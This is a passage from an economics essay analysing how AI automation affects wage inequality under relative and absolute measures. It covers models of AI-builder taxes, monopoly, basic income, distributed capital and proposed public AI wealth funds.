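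Retraining does not narrow the wage ratio between engineers and replaceable workers in this model. Having more engineers would normally lower their pay, but it also makes AI cheaper, which lowers the replaceable wage by the same proportion. Jackson and Kanik still favour retraining because more people get the higher wage. Its effect on inequality depends on the measure. In an example without the third group, replaceable workers earn 30 thousand and engineers earn 120 thousand. If retraining raises engineers from a third of the workforce to half, the Gini falls from 0.333 to 0.300, while the absolute Gini rises from 20 to 22.5 thousand.

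### Three goals and their tax paths

Since output grows, a tax on AI builders can pay for transfers that leave nobody worse off than before AI. Jackson and Kanik compare using such a tax to maintain replaceable workers' consumption with using it to maintain their share of output. They call these absolute and relative targets, but the first is about living standards, not inequality. Someone who measures inequality by absolute differences would have a third goal of stopping the money gap from growing.

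The table applies their formulas to all three. Before AI, there are four replaceable workers for each builder. Each replaceable worker earns 50 thousand and each builder earns 200 thousand. Only builders make AI.

| AI productivity (1 when firms start using it) | Replaceable wage (thousands) | Builder's wage (thousands) | Tax on builders to keep replaceable workers at 50 | Tax to keep their share of output | Tax to keep the gap at 150 |
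|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.25 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 28% | 31% |
| 4 | 25 | 400 | 25% | 38% | 45% |
| 9 | 17 | 600 | 22% | 44% | 58% |
| 25 | 10 | 1,000 | 16% | 48% | 67% |

Protecting replaceable workers' consumption requires a tax rate that rises and then falls. The shortfall can never exceed 50 thousand per replaceable worker, while builders' wages grow without limit, so a shrinking fraction of those wages is enough to cover it. Keeping the replaceable workers' share of output constant requires a rate that keeps rising, because the ratio between the two groups' market wages keeps growing. Keeping the money gap constant requires an even higher rate.

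By the last row, the three goals lead to very different distributions. Replaceable workers and builders end up with 50,000 and 840,000 respectively under the first goal, 130,000 and 520,000 under the second, and 178,000 and 328,000 under the third. Under all three, everyone has at least as much as before AI.

If replaceable workers also help to build AI, the ratio can stop widening. Suppose they earn half the wages paid in AI production. Once AI is about 1.7 times as productive as at the start, it has taken over all their old tasks, and they all work on building it. The consumption tax rises throughout this transition, because it would have peaked only at a productivity of 2. Afterwards all wages grow in proportion to output, so the ratio stays constant while the gap keeps growing. But Jackson and Kanik find that the ratio widens indefinitely if AI can also replace these workers in building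 AI.

The model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. This is a strong assumption at a tax rate of 25 percent and an extreme one at 67 percent, and it makes the third goal look easier to reach than it would be. Jackson and Kanik say that "builders" can stand for anyone who owns something scarce that AI production needs, including chips, energy and land.

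### When one company controls AI

A monopoly sells less AI at a higher price, which slows the replacement of workers. In the example, when AI is four times as productive as at the start, replaceable workers earn about 35 thousand under the monopoly instead of 25 thousand without it, and builders earn 289 thousand instead of 400 thousand. The ratio between their incomes is about 8 instead of 16, and the gap is 254 thousand instead of 375 thousand. Even if one person takes all the monopoly's profit, the Gini is about 0.53 instead of 0.60, and the absolute Gini is about 50 thousand instead of 60 thousand. Inequality is therefore lower under the monopoly by both relative and absolute measures, although output is 5 percent lower.

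With redistribution, competition is better than monopoly for all workers. If replaceable workers keep their 50 thousand, builders can keep 300 thousand under competition, but only 227 thousand under an untaxed monopoly, or 251 thousand if the government takes half the profit. A price cap would restore the competitive output. A 100 percent profit tax would too, but only if, as Jackson and Kanik assume, a company that keeps none of its profit chooses that output.

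At first, a profit tax alone cannot raise enough to bring the four replaceable workers back to 50 thousand each. At four times the starting productivity, doing so costs 62 thousand per builder, but the monopoly earns 47 thousand. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profits exceed the cost once productivity reaches about 5.9 times its starting level. Until then, the government also has to tax builders. Keeping the workers' share of output constant takes a lower tax under monopoly, because market wages are less unequal.

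### Basic income and distributed capital

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey what governments could do if AI eventually did all essential work. They choose relative measures, which they call "scale-free". Their main measure is the variance of incomes after each income is divided by the mean, which equals the square of the coefficient of variation.

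They call a universal basic income, an equal unconditional payment to everyone, "neutral for inequality" by itself, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance unchanged. That is true of the ordinary variance, an absolute measure, but the payment also raises the mean, so their own scaled measure falls. When each of the five households receives the outside payment of 12, the variance stays at 2,200, while the scaled version falls from 0.611 to 0.424. They add in a footnote that the Gini would be "slightly affected", but here it falls by a sixth. They are right that the source of the money matters, though under a relative measure the payment itself accounts for much of the fall in inequality.

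Their other policies change who receives capital income. Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal stake in productive assets, which holders must not be able to sell, or ownership would concentrate again. The alternative is to tax capital and share out the revenue. If the five households earn wages of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and the two richest also receive 10 and 90 thousand from capital, giving everyone an equal part of a fifth of the capital changes their incomes to 24, 34, 44, 62 and 136 thousand. A 20 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, gives the same incomes. Either way, the Gini falls to 0.336 and the absolute Gini to 20.2 thousand. A flat tax on all income that raised the same amount, also shared equally, would lower the absolute Gini only to 21.7 thousand.

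For these policies the two kinds of measure give the same verdict, because the total does not change. They differ over a few others:

| Policy or change | Relative measure | Absolute measure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid for from outside | falls | no change |
| Capital tax with equal payments, or distributed capital | falls | falls |
| The same, while all incomes grow in proportion | stays at its lower level | rises with the economy |
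| Tax on AI software with equal payments, once software earns a tiny share of output | hardly changes | hardly changes in percentage terms, but can fall by more dollars than before |

Growiec and colleagues expect software to become abundant, so that the owners of scarce chips and robots collect nearly all the income. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would then lose its effect. But if software's share of income fell from 10 to 1 percent while output grew twentyfold, software income would still double in dollars, and so would the revenue from taxing it at a constant rate.

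They conclude, as Trammell and Patel do in arguing for a tax on capital, that only policies aimed at capital can work in the long run. They prefer distributing capital to taxing it because owners can hide taxable income or move it abroad, and would lobby for payments to grow more slowly than profits. This political point is speculative, and the arithmetic does not depend on it. Income leaving the country also shows a limit of both measures. If foreigners came to own all the capital in the example, the five households would have only their wages. The Gini would fall to 0.2 and the absolute Gini to 8 thousand, but none of them would be better off.

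### Fixed payments, indexed payments and ownership

Three transfer schemes that pay the same at first can diverge a great deal as the economy grows. Suppose a tax on capital income funds a payment of 4 thousand to each household. The government can keep the payment at 4 thousand, raise it in line with output, or give each household an equal share of a fifth of all capital income. Suppose AI then multiplies capital income by ten and leaves wages unchanged, so that total income quadruples.

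| | Poorest (thousands) | Richest (thousands) | Gini | Absolute Gini (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth, any of the three | 24 | 136 | 0.336 | 20.2 |
| After growth, no policy | 20 | 960 | 0.667 | 160.0 |
| After growth, fixed payment | 24 | 946 | 0.654 | 157.0 |
| After growth, payment tied to output | 36 | 904 | 0.616 | 147.8 |
| After growth, a fifth of capital income | 60 | 820 | 0.540 | 129.6 |

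The fixed payment soon has almost no effect on inequality by either measure, as Growiec and colleagues warn. A payment tied to output works better but falls behind capital income, which is growing faster than output. Capital income and output would grow at the same rate once almost all income came from capital. The ownership share limits inequality most, but inequality still rises by both measures. To keep the Gini at its original 0.387, the households would have to share 44 percent of capital income equally, and keeping the absolute Gini at 23.2 thousand would take 90 percent.

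Politicians and AI companies have proposed public stakes in the industry. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a June 2026 bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A 5 percent yearly dividend would pay every American a little over $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Donald Trump has also spoken warmly of making the public a partner in AI companies.

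The $1,000 is the first year's return on an ownership share, not a fixed payment. Sanders told reporters that it "will probably go up as AI becomes more prosperous", according to Gizmodo. But if the shares lost half their value, a 5 percent dividend would pay about $500, whereas a fixed payment would protect people's living standards in a crash.

The bill's effect on both measures follows from the flat-tax rule. Suppose AI shares are spread like other American shares, with the richest tenth of people holding 93 percent, and the shares all pay 5 percent a year. Before the tax, people in the top tenth receive about $19,100 each on average, and people in the other nine tenths about $160. Afterwards they receive $10,600 and $1,110. The ratio drops from about 120 to less than 10, and the gap halves. If the companies then double in value, the gap returns to its original size, and if they grow tenfold,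 it reaches about $95,000. The ratio stays the same in both cases. Neither Gini includes the votes attached to the shares, which a public commission would use to block harmful decisions.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the proposal does not specify how to finance the fund. Sam Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax on companies above a certain size, set at 2.5 percent of their market value and payable in shares.

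Under Altman's version, the public would own half of these companies after about 28 years if the fund never sold any shares. The remaining owners' share shrinks by about 2.5 percent each year, so relative inequality in ownership falls steadily, however fast the companies grow. But the money gap narrows only in years when the companies' value grows by less than about 2.6 percent. If AI companies do as well as their investors hope, that gap would widen for decades.
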